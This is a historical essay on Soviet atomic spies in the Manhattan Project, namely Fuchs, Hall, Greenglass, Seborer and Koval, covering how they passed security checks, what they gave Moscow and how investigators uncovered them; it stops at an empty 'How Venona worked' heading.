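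## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall: physicists who knew the bomb design

Klaus Fuchs, like May, came to the project as a British scientist, but he learned far more. From August 1944 he worked on the design of the bomb at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had joined the project at 18, began spying there that autumn. Neither knew about the other, according to the Department of Energy. Despite their surveillance, Groves's security staff caught no spies at Los Alamos, Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). Codebreakers exposed both men years later by reading old Soviet cables.

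### Clearance on British word

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in the early 1930s and spoke for it at public meetings. He went into hiding after the Nazis took power and reached England in September 1933. When the war began, the physicist Max Born, who employed him in Edinburgh, gave him a reference as an anti-Nazi who had belonged to the Social Democratic Party until 1932. The reference omitted that the party had expelled him for offering to speak for the Communist candidate for president. The British still interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada, and let him return at the end of the year.

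In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, asked Fuchs to join Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project. MI5, the British security service, had concerns about Fuchs. He got his clearance anyway, with Peierls vouching for him (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*). Many other British scientists with Communist sympathies received wartime clearances because the authorities, like Groves in Oppenheimer's case, put winning the war first.

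Fuchs came to New York in late 1943 with a group of British scientists joining the Manhattan Project. According to an FBI summary of the case, Groves accepted them because the British Supply Mission assured him that British security had cleared them all before they travelled. The District never asked for an investigation of Fuchs or anyone else in the group. It gave the FBI his name on 28 March 1944, after the FBI had asked who the British scientists were, and reported in August that he was moving to Los Alamos. The FBI could not investigate him on its own initiative because it had agreed with General Strong in April 1943 to investigate people on the atomic project only if military intelligence asked.

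The FBI compiled this summary after Fuchs's arrest, when it had good reason to show that the Army had kept it out. But the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that replaced the District in 1947, acted the same way. When Fuchs visited the United States again that November, the Commission cleared him by letter at a British official's request, and the FBI found no record that anyone had asked it to check his name. In February 1950 the Commission's general manager explained that it accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those governments accepted American ones. The next month the FBI proposed that foreign governments send a report of their investigation with each clearance. Until then the Americans had apparently relied on the result of the British check without seeing the doubts behind it.

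### What Fuchs's jobs let him see

In New York, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, the method used at K-25. Compartmentalization limited what he knew about the rest of the project. His courier, Harry Gold, reported after their first meeting that Fuchs had said the Americans were withholding a great deal from the British. Fuchs knew that Berkeley had developed a separation method using electricity and magnets, but he could say only that it was in use at a place called "Camp Y". The magnets were at Oak Ridge, not at Los Alamos (Site Y).

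Fuchs nearly stayed in New York. In the summer of 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, wrote to a colleague that he did not want Hans Bethe, the head of the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, to ask for Fuchs. If Groves raised the idea, Chadwick wanted Bethe to say that Fuchs would not be especially useful there. Chadwick argued that Fuchs's expertise was in diffusion, and Britain might decide to build its own diffusion plant. In a commentary on the letter, Cathcart writes that Fuchs himself was reluctant to go. If so, his move to Los Alamos, the most valuable post a spy could have had, was not part of a Soviet plan.

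At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked under Bethe on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. A simpler method, firing one piece of metal into another as in a gun, worked for uranium-235. But plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction too early in a gun design and waste most of the explosion. The explosives therefore had to compress the core from all sides at nearly the same moment. After Edward Teller refused to calculate how the metal would behave, Fuchs did some of the calculations. Bethe later called him "one of the most valuable men in my division". Fuchs was among the scientists who watched the first test in July 1945.

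### Offering himself, and the handover to Harry Gold

Fuchs approached the Soviets before he knew anything about Los Alamos. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he contacted Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German Communist, in late 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and Kuczynski put him in touch with a GRU officer. The Department of Energy also dates his approach to late 1941. The British National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, a catalogue summary of his MI5 file, gives 1942, possibly because Fuchs said in his confession that he had spied since that year. From 1942 he regularly met Kuczynski's sister, Ursula Beurton, in Banbury in Oxfordshire and gave her secret documents. He was already breaking the Official Secrets Act when he became a British subject in July 1942 and signed a declaration under it.

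Fuchs said in his 1950 confession that he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on an atomic bomb was under way. The British National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* includes this extract.

When Fuchs moved to New York, the GRU transferred him to the NKGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service. The NKGB assigned him to Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had been passing industrial secrets to the Soviet Union since the 1930s. Wellerstein explains that Fuchs needed a courier because American agents were watching both weapons scientists and Soviet officials, and a meeting between the two would have attracted attention. Gold belonged to neither group, so nobody had a reason to notice him.

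Fuchs and Gold first met on the Lower East Side of Manhattan, then had dinner at a restaurant on Third Avenue. They agreed that, if anyone asked how they knew each other, they would say they had struck up a conversation in neighbouring seats at a New York Philharmonic concert at Carnegie Hall. Gold was to look up a concert and copy down the programme, but he did not think he ever looked one up.

### Dating the meetings

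Gold told the FBI in May 1950 that Fuchs had given him information five times: twice in New York in the spring and summer of 1944, once in Cambridge, Massachusetts, very early in 1945, and twice in Santa Fe, in June and late September 1945. They also had meetings at which Fuchs handed over nothing.

Soviet cables help to date the New York meetings. NOVA's *Read Venona Intercepts* includes a cable of 9 February 1944 about a meeting between "Rest" and "Goose", the cover names of Fuchs and Gold. This fits Gold's recollection that the arrangement began very early that year. A cable of 15 June refers to MSN-12, a technical report by Fuchs. Soviet intelligence lost contact with him that summer, when he missed a meeting and then the alternative one. The Department of Energy dates the loss of contact to early 1944, which is too early given the June cable.

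Gold's Soviet handler was Anatoly Yatskov, an intelligence officer who posed as a consular clerk and whom Gold knew as "John". Yatskov gave him an address for Fuchs on West 77th Street. Gold went there carrying a Thomas Mann novel with Fuchs's name and address written inside the cover, so that he could claim to be returning it. Fuchs had already left. Yatskov then sent Gold to Cambridge, where Fuchs's sister, Kristel Heineman, lived with her family. The family was away on holiday when he first called. He went back in the autumn and spoke to her, and he saw Fuchs in Cambridge early in the new year.

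This meeting is easy to miss in accounts of Fuchs's spying at Los Alamos that start in Santa Fe in June 1945. Gold, recalling it five years later, thought it was probably in January. He could be wrong by some weeks, but the search that led up to the meeting makes it unlikely that he confused it with the one in June. Robert Lamphere, an FBI agent on the case, said in an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he was sure Gold had told the complete truth as far as he could remember. Moscow therefore had a source in the Theoretical Division again several months before the first bomb test.

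In June 1945 Fuchs and Gold met at the Castillo Street Bridge in Santa Fe, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*. Fuchs told the Soviets that month that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July and use the weapon against Japan, and he told them where the test would take place. After the September meeting Gold took a bus to Albuquerque, a plane to Kansas City and trains to Chicago, New York and Philadelphia. He insisted that he took this roundabout route because it was the only transport he could get, not to shake off pursuers.

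### What Fuchs handed over, and how it left the site

After his arrest, Fuchs told British officials that he had given the Soviets the theory of implosion and a sketch of the plutonium bomb and its components, with the important dimensions. He had explained why a gun-type bomb would not work with reactor-made plutonium. He had also described the initiator, a device he helped invent, which sits at the centre of the bomb and releases neutrons at the right moment. He had given the Soviets the critical masses of plutonium and uranium-235 (the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction), which had taken the Americans a long time to settle. He had also passed on information about the diffusion process, the alloy used in the plutonium core, and approximate production rates for plutonium and uranium-235.

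Fuchs could write down what he worked on every day, so he had no need to steal the sketch from a safe, and a few sheets of paper were easy to carry. He and Peierls were the only members of the British group at Los Alamos who owned cars, so he could drive off the mesa on his own. The travel rules barred residents from Santa Fe, where he met Gold twice in 1945, so he must have either had permission or ignored the rule. He delivered his reports by hand, so the mail censors never saw them.

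### How investigators identified Fuchs

Fuchs returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, told MI5 late that year that he was worried about Fuchs. Kassimeris and Price write that MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his handlers. The Soviet services had reason to be careful. Lamphere said the defections of Gouzenko and of Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had worked for Soviet intelligence, had changed everything for a time. Fuchs began passing secrets again in late 1947 and, by his own account, last did so in February or March 1949.

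The evidence against him came from Venona, an American programme begun in 1943 that decrypted some Soviet intelligence cables. In April 1949 the FBI and British intelligence discussed the cables about Rest. MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, who were both German-born and had been in New York, and intercepted their mail and telephone calls. On 29 August the FBI obtained a copy of the report that Rest had passed on in June 1944, and its author was K. Fuchs. The FBI claimed the identification as its own, but MI5 says it had already been intercepting his mail since July. A speaker in a talk published by the University of Oxford (2020) said that Fuchs would have got away with it but for the cables.

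In September the FBI sent British intelligence other information it held on Fuchs. His name was in a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents, and in the notebook of Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician who had sent him magazines while Fuchs was interned. Heineman's husband had been a member of the Communist Party in Cambridge. None of this proved espionage, but an investigation of Fuchs might have examined it.

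MI5 could not use the decrypted cables in court without revealing that the codebreakers had read them, and its intercepts produced nothing incriminating, so it needed a confession. Fuchs's father had accepted a post in Communist East Germany, and William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, used this as a reason to discuss Fuchs's personal life with him. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about the spying. Fuchs denied spying then, but confessed on 24 January 1950. In his signed statement he said he had been given the choice of admitting it and staying at Harwell or leaving, which suggests he did not expect to go to prison.

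Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February. He pleaded guilty, and on 1 March the judge gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he served nine years and then moved to East Germany. The British did not let the FBI question him until 20 May, and the FBI complained that the delay had hindered its search for his American contacts. Gold signed a confession in Philadelphia on 22 May, and Fuchs identified him from photographs during the FBI interviews. The case also led the three wartime partners to suspend talks on atomic matters, but according to *What's the context?* (2020), by British government historians, it did not change the fundamentals of their cooperation.

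### Theodore Hall

Hall, a New Yorker, started college at 14 and graduated in physics from Harvard at 18. John Van Vleck, a professor there, recommended him to the project, and he became the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. An ordinary background check was unlikely to turn up much on a student that young. Unlike Fuchs, he had not been a party activist abroad and did not need another government to vouch for him.

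Hall first helped determine the critical mass of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He then moved to implosion experiments and led a team while still a teenager. He worked on tests of whether the core behaved as Fuchs calculated it should.

In October 1944 Hall went to New York on leave, supposedly to spend his nineteenth birthday at home. He visited Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in Manhattan, where an employee referred him to Sergey Kurnakov, a journalist who wrote on military affairs. Hall did not know at first that Kurnakov also worked for Soviet intelligence. Hall gave him a report on the scientists at Los Alamos, conditions there and the basic science of the bomb. Hall's friend and former Harvard roommate Saville Sax took the same report to the Soviet consulate, pretending to ask about relatives in the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy dates Hall's contact to November, when Kurnakov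 wrote his report on Hall.

Kurnakov noted Hall's unpolished boots and slipping socks, but thought him "sharp and flexible as a sword" in conversation. He added that the Army was about to draft Hall and that Hall expected to keep his job in uniform, for less pay. Hall later served in the Special Engineer Detachment.

Half a century later, Hall said he had feared what might happen if only the United States had atomic weapons after the war. He said he had planned only a brief meeting to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed, but the report he brought to that first meeting went further. Wellerstein doubts Hall's explanation, because it was easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that ego played a large part.

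Over the next year Hall gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and several methods of purifying plutonium. Sax was his courier until the spring of 1945, when Sax returned to Harvard full-time. Lona Cohen, an American who worked for Soviet intelligence, then took over. Both couriers were outsiders, but like Gold they did not need to pass a guard, because an employee with a valid badge carried the information out of the laboratory.

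Army security withdrew Hall's clearance in June 1946, but for the wrong reason. It had discovered a letter from his British sister-in-law, who joked that she had heard he was working on something that made a big bang and asked him to send one for Guy Fawkes Day. The Army had also noticed left-wing publications that he had received at Los Alamos over the previous year. He left with an honourable discharge and a citation, and nobody accused him of spying.

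In January 1950 codebreakers read a cable that named Hall and Sax, with the names misspelled. FBI agents questioned Hall in March 1951, and he admitted nothing. According to the Department of Energy, he was never charged because the government was unwilling to expose Venona in open court. Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, also thought a court would reject the cables as hearsay. Wellerstein adds that the FBI could not use Gold against Hall, because Gold had never been his courier.

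Dave Lindorff, a journalist who obtained Hall's FBI file in 2021, argues that the head of Air Force investigations obstructed the FBI to protect Hall's brother Edward, one of the Air Force's leading missile engineers. That may have made it easier to drop the case, but the lack of usable evidence is enough to explain the outcome. Prosecutors would have had the same problem with Fuchs if he had kept denying everything.

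### Why Moscow wanted a second report

Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet security chief who later ran the bomb project, distrusted much of the intelligence he received about atomic research. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that in 1941 Beria thought the reports were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Implosion would have been a good subject for such a trick because it was difficult and required new explosives work, and a false dimension could have wasted scarce plutonium and years of effort.

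A single source could not settle Soviet doubts about the intelligence, because he might be mistaken or American counterintelligence might be feeding him false information. Hall and Fuchs had been recruited separately, used different couriers and worked on implosion in different ways. If their reports agreed on how the bomb worked, a deception would have required the Americans to mislead a theorist and an experimenter consistently, in jobs where each would have noticed results that made no sense. Hall's material was less detailed, but the Department of Energy calls it an important supplement to and confirmation of what Fuchs supplied.

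The order of events suggests that the Soviets also used Fuchs's information to check Hall's. When Hall walked into Amtorg, they had lost touch with Fuchs and did not know where he was. Fuchs's first delivery from Los Alamos came some months later, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, probably used it to test what Hall had already told them. Agreement between the two reports was good evidence that they were genuine, but it could not reveal an error that everyone at Los Alamos shared, since both men drew on the same laboratory's work.

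### What both men were entitled to know

Fuchs and Hall could learn the core of what they passed to Moscow through their jobs, without breaking in anywhere or tricking colleagues. Fuchs had to understand implosion for his work in Bethe's division, and Hall's team could not run its experiments without knowing what they were meant to test. Both men would therefore have had this information even under Groves's need-to-know rule.

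Stricter rules could have kept other information from Fuchs. Despite the 1943 limits on who could see production estimates, he later gave the Soviets approximate production rates for plutonium and uranium-235. He also told them what he had learned about the hydrogen bomb, including from lectures that Enrico Fermi gave at the laboratory in the autumn of 1945. Fuchs needed the dimensions in his sketch for his work on the plutonium bomb, but he did not need Fermi's lectures for it.

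## Greenglass, Seborer and Koval: drafted soldiers who spied

Hall served at Los Alamos in the Army's Special Engineer Detachment. At least three other members of the detachment spied for the Soviet Union. David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos, and George Koval worked at Oak Ridge and then in Dayton, Ohio. The Army assigned these three through its ordinary system for placing soldiers, whereas Hall and Fuchs had joined the project because physicists recommended them.

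### How soldiers reached the project

By 1943 the project could hire almost no one with a scientific education except junior scientists, many of whom were liable to the draft. According to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, General Somervell created the Special Engineer Detachment in May 1943 so that qualified enlisted men could work on the bomb instead of going into combat. By 1945 it had more than 3,000 soldiers, 1,800 of them at Los Alamos. According to *Scientists in uniform*, an article on the detachment, they began arriving there in October 1943, and 42 per cent of the laboratory's staff wore uniforms.

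The Army chose men for the detachment for their useful skills and did not require a degree. According to *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025), about 29 per cent of the detachment were college graduates. Greenglass had dropped out of engineering school and become a machinist. Seborer had been studying electrical engineering at Ohio State University. Koval came through the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent academically talented soldiers to college. The Army closed the programme in early 1944 and sent most of its students to the infantry, but it picked Koval and about a dozen of his classmates at the City College of New York for the detachment.

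The Army chose these soldiers for their skills before clearing them, so the background check was probably the first time anyone asked about their loyalties. A physicist, by contrast, had a professor or colleagues who could describe his opinions. Koval had grown up in Iowa, and his parents, brother and wife were in the Soviet Union, but he told people that he was a native New Yorker, an only child and an unmarried orphan. Neighbours in Sioux City told the FBI in the 1950s that he had spoken openly of his Communist beliefs as a boy.

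Soviet intelligence did not arrange any of these postings, as far as historians can tell. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Greenglass was sent to Los Alamos by luck, and that Koval was assigned to the project by luck too. Koval's biographer, Ann Hagedorn, cannot say exactly how he came to be at Oak Ridge, according to a review in The Forward. But the detachment was recruiting thousands of technically trained young men, so it was likely to take in some Communists. All three also had a link to Soviet intelligence outside the Army. Koval was already a Soviet agent, Greenglass's brother-in-law ran a spy network, and a friend of Seborer's family was a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company that Hall had visited.

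### Greenglass and the Rosenbergs

Greenglass spent a few weeks at Oak Ridge in the summer of 1944 before the Army moved him to Los Alamos. There he machined models of the plutonium bomb's explosive lenses, the blocks of explosive shaped to make the blast press evenly on the core from all sides.

Greenglass let his wife, Ruth, know he was working on a big project in New Mexico. She told his sister Ethel and Ethel's husband, Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a large industrial spy network for the NKGB. Soviet officers had briefed Rosenberg about the atomic project, so he realised where Greenglass must be working.

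Julius Rosenberg could not safely visit David Greenglass. According to Haynes, Army counterintelligence already knew that Rosenberg belonged to the Communist Party, and he had lost a job on military electronics because of it. Ruth could visit her husband without arousing suspicion, so the Rosenbergs recruited her first. She went to New Mexico, where David agreed to spy, and they completed the arrangements when he came to New York on leave in late 1944. Information then passed from David through Ruth and Julius to the NKGB.

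Ruth later rented an apartment in Albuquerque, outside the 40-mile zone closed to employees' families, and David spent weekends there on Army passes. The apartment was well beyond the reach of the laboratory's guards, so a courier could visit. Harry Gold went there on one of his 1945 trips to see Fuchs and collected information from Greenglass.

The NKGB made a serious mistake by using the same courier, Gold, for two spies at one laboratory. Haynes thinks it had nobody else to send. When the FBI searched Gold's home in 1950, agents found a map of Santa Fe, and Gold confessed. He could not name the soldier he had met in Albuquerque, but he remembered the address, and the FBI soon learned that Ruth Greenglass had rented the apartment. David Greenglass confessed within a day or two and named his brother-in-law as his recruiter.

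Greenglass received a 15-year sentence, and prosecutors never formally charged Ruth. The Rosenbergs refused to cooperate, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953. Haynes argues that there would have been no Rosenberg case if Gold had not met Greenglass. That may be too strong, because the decrypted Soviet cables included cover names for both couples. But the FBI could not use similar evidence against Hall in court, so without Gold's confession it might have had suspects but no case.

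### How investigators and historians found Seborer

The FBI had known about Oscar Seborer since 1955, but for decades the public knew nothing about him. Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, using a few dozen pages among the tens of thousands that the FBI released in 2011.

The FBI learned about Oscar Seborer from Isidore Needleman, the Amtorg lawyer, who had been friends with Seborer's eldest brother, Max, since they were students at Cornell. Oscar, his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife Miriam and her mother had left for Europe in July 1951 and stopped writing a year later. Needleman wanted to know whether they had reached Moscow safely, so he asked Jack Childs, a fellow Communist who was an FBI informant, to inquire through party leaders in Canada.

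Childs pretended to need more information before he could help. In 1955 Needleman told him, "Oscar was in New Mexico—you know what I mean", and a hidden FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed Childs's account. That November Needleman wrote the four travellers' names on paper. Beside Oscar's he added, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper.

The second body of evidence comes from Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist who copied extracts from KGB files into notebooks. In a 1947 message, Moscow asked its officers in America to get back in touch with a group that someone at Amtorg had organised. Three members were brothers, and one of them, cover-named GODSEND, had supplied information from Los Alamos. Moscow wanted to know whether he could return there. Seborer applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos in May 1947 and withdrew the application a month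 later.

The KGB message does not name GODSEND. But three brothers, a contact at Amtorg and an attempt to return to Los Alamos are hard to explain as coincidence, and these details match what Needleman said in private eight years later.

The FBI could do little with what it knew, because a full investigation would have shown Needleman that Childs was an informant. Childs and his brother Morris were the FBI's best sources on the Communist Party's dealings with Moscow. The Seborers were also already out of reach, and Oscar died in Moscow in 2015.

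### Was Seborer the most damaging spy?

In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos and that his knowledge "played a crucial role" in the speed with which Moscow copied the bomb. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos who traced Seborer's jobs through the laboratory's records, disputes this in *Oscar Seborer*.

Seborer started work there on 21 December 1944, as a private and a physics laboratory assistant. His section built electronics for measuring test explosions and circuits for firing all the bomb's detonators at once. In April 1945 his group lent him to a team preparing measurements for the first bomb test. On 7 May, the day the laboratory rehearsed the test with 100 tons of explosive, his group leader asked for him back. Twelve days later the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, wanted him again because he would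 be "extremely valuable". Seborer helped monitor the shock the bomb sent through the ground, and after the war he worked in the division that assembled and stockpiled weapons.

Carr argues that Seborer's work was useful but gave him a narrow view of the project. Only the scientific staff had broad access to information at Los Alamos, and Carr found no evidence that Seborer counted as staff. He would have known the firing circuit well, along with some measurement techniques and perhaps the steps of assembly. Carr doubts that he had access to the chemistry of the explosives or the design of the lenses, and says he would have known nothing about enriching uranium or making plutonium.

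The *Times* relied on letters from 1956, when the FBI asked the laboratory to check parts of the bureau's report on Seborer. The FBI had suggested that he could have worked out "the physical mechanics of the atomic bomb". Ralph Carlisle Smith, the laboratory's head of security, replied that someone with a limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have learned in that division that implosion squeezes the metal until it explodes. This was the general idea of the weapon, far short of a design. Smith had received only fragments of the FBI report and did not remember Seborer.

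Carr infers what Seborer saw from what the rules allowed, which is a weak point in the argument. Smith confirmed that staff could leave a safe open if someone with authorised access was watching it, and the night patrols often found papers left out. Carr accepts that a spy would probably have tried to see more than his job required.

But no one has found a record of what Seborer handed over, so the *Times* had no direct evidence for its claim either. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) repeats Carr's conclusion and describes Seborer as having "a limited view of the overall project". The laboratory has some interest in showing that its rules worked, but the list of Seborer's jobs supports that description.

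Other evidence about Seborer's importance is mixed. Needleman's "formula" suggests something large, but he was a lawyer and may not have understood the papers he passed on. According to the 1947 message, Moscow had "hardly" used the group for espionage. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer might have given more to the GRU before the KGB took over his group in 1945. They note that Needleman had worked with Arthur Adams, the GRU officer who handled Clarence Hiskey, and that Adams had notes on Oak Ridge experiments when Seborer was working there.

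This is possible, but it would explain a leak from Oak Ridge better than one from Los Alamos, because the FBI had been following Adams for about four months by the time Seborer reached New Mexico. Seborer received a Soviet medal, the Order of the Red Star, in 1964. Klehr and Haynes take the medal as a sign that his contribution mattered, but Carr calls it a fairly common award.

### Koval at Oak Ridge and Dayton

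Koval was a trained agent before he became an American soldier. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* traces his life from FBI files, Russian sources and interviews with former colleagues. He grew up in Sioux City, Iowa, and studied engineering for two and a half years before his parents took the family to the Soviet Union in 1932. He graduated in chemical technology in Moscow in 1939, and the GRU recruited him around then. In October 1940 he arrived in San Francisco on a small tanker. He later wrote that he "just walked out through the control point" with the captain, the captain's wife and their little daughter.

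Koval used his real name in New York and worked for an electrical supply company that served as cover for a GRU station. His handlers wanted him to collect information on chemical weapons and did not want him in the Army. The company got him a one-year deferment from February 1942, but the Army drafted him when it ran out, and this led to his place in the Manhattan Project.

From about the middle of 1944, Koval was a health physics officer at Oak Ridge and measured radiation throughout the site. According to FBI files, he had top-secret clearance. Arnold Kramish, a fellow soldier who worked in another laboratory there, said Koval was one of very few people with access to the entire programme. Kramish was a friend and may have exaggerated, but Koval's job did require him to go wherever there was radioactive material. Supervisors could limit what the calutron operators saw because the operators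 stayed at their controls. Restricting a radiation monitor in the same way would have left some workers unprotected.

On 27 June 1945 the Army moved Koval to Dayton, where a secret laboratory was producing polonium for the plutonium bomb's initiator, its source of neutrons. He was a health physics officer there too and could again move around freely. He never worked at Los Alamos, although some accounts place him there.

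The Army discharged Koval in 1946. He finished his degree in New York, sailed for France in October 1948 and never came back. The FBI began investigating him in the mid-1950s and swore his former colleagues to secrecy. In 2002 the Russian historian Vladimir Lota wrote about a GRU spy with the cover name DELMAR without giving his real name. In November 2007 President Vladimir Putin posthumously made Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation and publicly identified him as DELMAR.

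### The polonium claim

American records and the recollections of his colleagues establish where Koval worked. Almost everything known about what he sent to Moscow comes from Russia, and the details come from one author, Lota. In Lota's account, Koval kept track of Oak Ridge's polonium, reported production figures through a contact called CLYDE, and reported that the polonium was going to Los Alamos.

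The boldest claim is that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb followed a "recipe" Koval had supplied. It appeared in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper, when he received his award. The newspaper was celebrating a new national hero, and the GRU and the former KGB had been quarrelling over which of them deserved more credit for the Soviet bomb. The claim may still be true, but these circumstances are a reason to want documentary evidence.

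Koval filed an estimated 100 pages for the GRU, but David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, found no sign of them in seven volumes of documents on the Soviet nuclear project, according to HistoryNet's *American Who Infiltrated the Manhattan Project for the Soviets Honored in Russia*. Holloway's description is more modest than the newspaper's. He said Koval knew that polonium from Oak Ridge played some role in the bomb, which would have helped the Soviets connect the work at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

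Fuchs was also a better source for Moscow on the device itself, because he had helped invent it and could explain what it did and how it fitted into the bomb. Koval could have added how the Americans produced and purified polonium, which Fuchs, as a theorist at Los Alamos, had little reason to know. The Russian claim is plausible if "recipe" means the production method, but Fuchs is the more likely source if it means the design.

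Koval's later life is weak evidence against the grander version of his story. He wrote to Kramish that he received no high awards on his return and left the Soviet Army in 1949 as an untrained rifleman. The GRU's only help was getting him a job as a laboratory assistant. He blamed official anti-Semitism and the suspicion that someone with his background might be an American spy, so his poor treatment does not prove that his reports were worthless.

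### The sources known by code names

Other sources appear in Soviet records under cover names, and some accounts of the project still describe them as unidentified. The Department of Energy describes a source called FOGEL as an engineer or scientist on the fringes of the project who turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons. It describes QUANTUM as an American who supplied secret information about gaseous diffusion in the summer of 1943 and then disappeared from view. The department's account relies mainly on works from 1999 or earlier.

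Haynes and Harvey Klehr later worked with Vassiliev on the book *Spies* (2009). In his 2017 interview, Haynes described two men who fit FOGEL and QUANTUM, but he did not use the cover names, so the match is inferred from the details he gave.

FOGEL was probably Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whose father had helped found the Communist Party in Kansas. Rosenberg, who knew him as a fellow student, urged him to apply to Kellex, the company that designed the K-25 plant. McNutt worked in its New York office and made several trips to Oak Ridge. Kellex and the NKGB both wanted him to move there, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York. According to the Department of Energy, the move he refused was to Los Alamos, so one of the accounts is probably wrong about the place.

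QUANTUM resembles Boris Podolsky, a Russian-born theoretical physicist who had written a famous paper with Albert Einstein. In 1943 he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and handed over a memorandum on gaseous diffusion. He did not work on the project but had heard about it from colleagues. He wanted a senior scientific post in the Soviet Union, but Soviet officers lost interest after several meetings.

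The Department of Energy also says that FOGEL's cover name later became PERSEUS. Memoirs by KGB officers in the early 1990s described PERSEUS as an unidentified spy inside Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes conclude that PERSEUS never existed and that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

MAR is harder to trace. The Department of Energy describes him as a physicist who began supplying information in 1943 and moved to Hanford that October. The only source it cites for this is a book by Christopher Andrew and the former KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin. A spy at Hanford would have been well placed to report on the production reactors, but without his real name nobody can check what job he had there. Haynes said in 2017 that historians still could not match some of the cover names in the decrypted cables to real people.

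In the last case, which has no cover name, a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944, left a package containing many secret documents about the project and hurried away. Soviet officers tried to find and recruit him but never learned who he was, so their files are unlikely to identify him. He also had no handler or regular meetings that American agents could have watched.

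### What a technician could pass on

Greenglass could draw the shapes he machined and smuggle out a sample of his work. Klehr and Haynes write that he gave the Soviets a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism, which a physicist who worked only on paper could not have done. But he could not calculate why a lens needed a particular curve. Carr considers Greenglass's and Seborer's access roughly equal in value, since each knew one part of the implosion system.

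Fuchs knew how the parts worked together. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend meetings that brought the divisions together, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He also wrote, in a form he filled in at Los Alamos in June 1945, that he had developed the theory of the control system for the gaseous diffusion plant. Soviet scientists could ask him why a dimension mattered or what would happen if they changed it, questions neither soldier could have answered.

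Soviet intelligence still valued people with practical knowledge. Haynes says officers turned Podolsky away because the Soviet Union had plenty of good theoretical physicists and needed people who were working on an actual bomb. In the 1947 message, Moscow regretted that Greenglass the machinist, Seborer the technician and Hall the physicist had moved to other jobs. When Greenglass left the Army in March 1946, Soviet officers urged him to study at the University of Chicago to get back into atomic research, and offered to pay his tuition. The university rejected his application.

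## Why security missed these spies and what the Soviet Union gained

When the University of Chicago turned Greenglass down, Western investigators had identified only one of the six spies in the table below, Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian part of the project. The Department of Energy says that in February 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence what he knew. Igor Gouzenko's defection in Ottawa that September exposed him, and American officials heard quickly. CIA's document collection *The American Response to Soviet Espionage* includes a letter from the agency's Gouzenko file that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote on 24 September.

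| Spy | Post | Controls he passed | How investigators found him | First espionage to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | New York, then the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos | British clearance, which the District accepted without its own check | Decrypted cables, then his confession | Late 1941 to 1949: about 8 years |
| Theodore Hall | Implosion experiments at Los Alamos | A professor's recommendation and a background check | Decrypted cable | October 1944 to January 1950: about 5 years |
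| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Army selection and clearance | His courier's confession | Late 1944 to 1950: about 5½ years |
| Oscar Seborer | Electronics technician at Los Alamos | Army selection and clearance | An FBI informant | Between 1944 and 1947, to 1955: 8 to 11 years |
| George Koval | Radiation safety at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Army selection and top-secret clearance, with a false family history | FBI inquiry | About 1944 to the mid-1950s: about 10 years |
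| Allan Nunn May | Canadian project, with visits to Chicago | Selection for the British team, and three admissions to the Chicago laboratory | Gouzenko's defection | February to September 1945: about 7 months |

Discovery here means the point when investigators had good reason to think the man was a spy. For Koval and Seborer, that came decades before the public heard of them. Some starting dates are approximate. For example, nobody knows when Koval sent his first report from the project.

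No guard, censor or undercover agent where the six men worked identified any of them as a spy. In at least five cases the evidence came from the Soviet side, through a defector, intercepted cables, a courier or a lawyer whose friend informed on him. May was exposed most quickly because Gouzenko had access to current papers, while the cables that exposed Fuchs and Hall were several years old.

### How Venona worked

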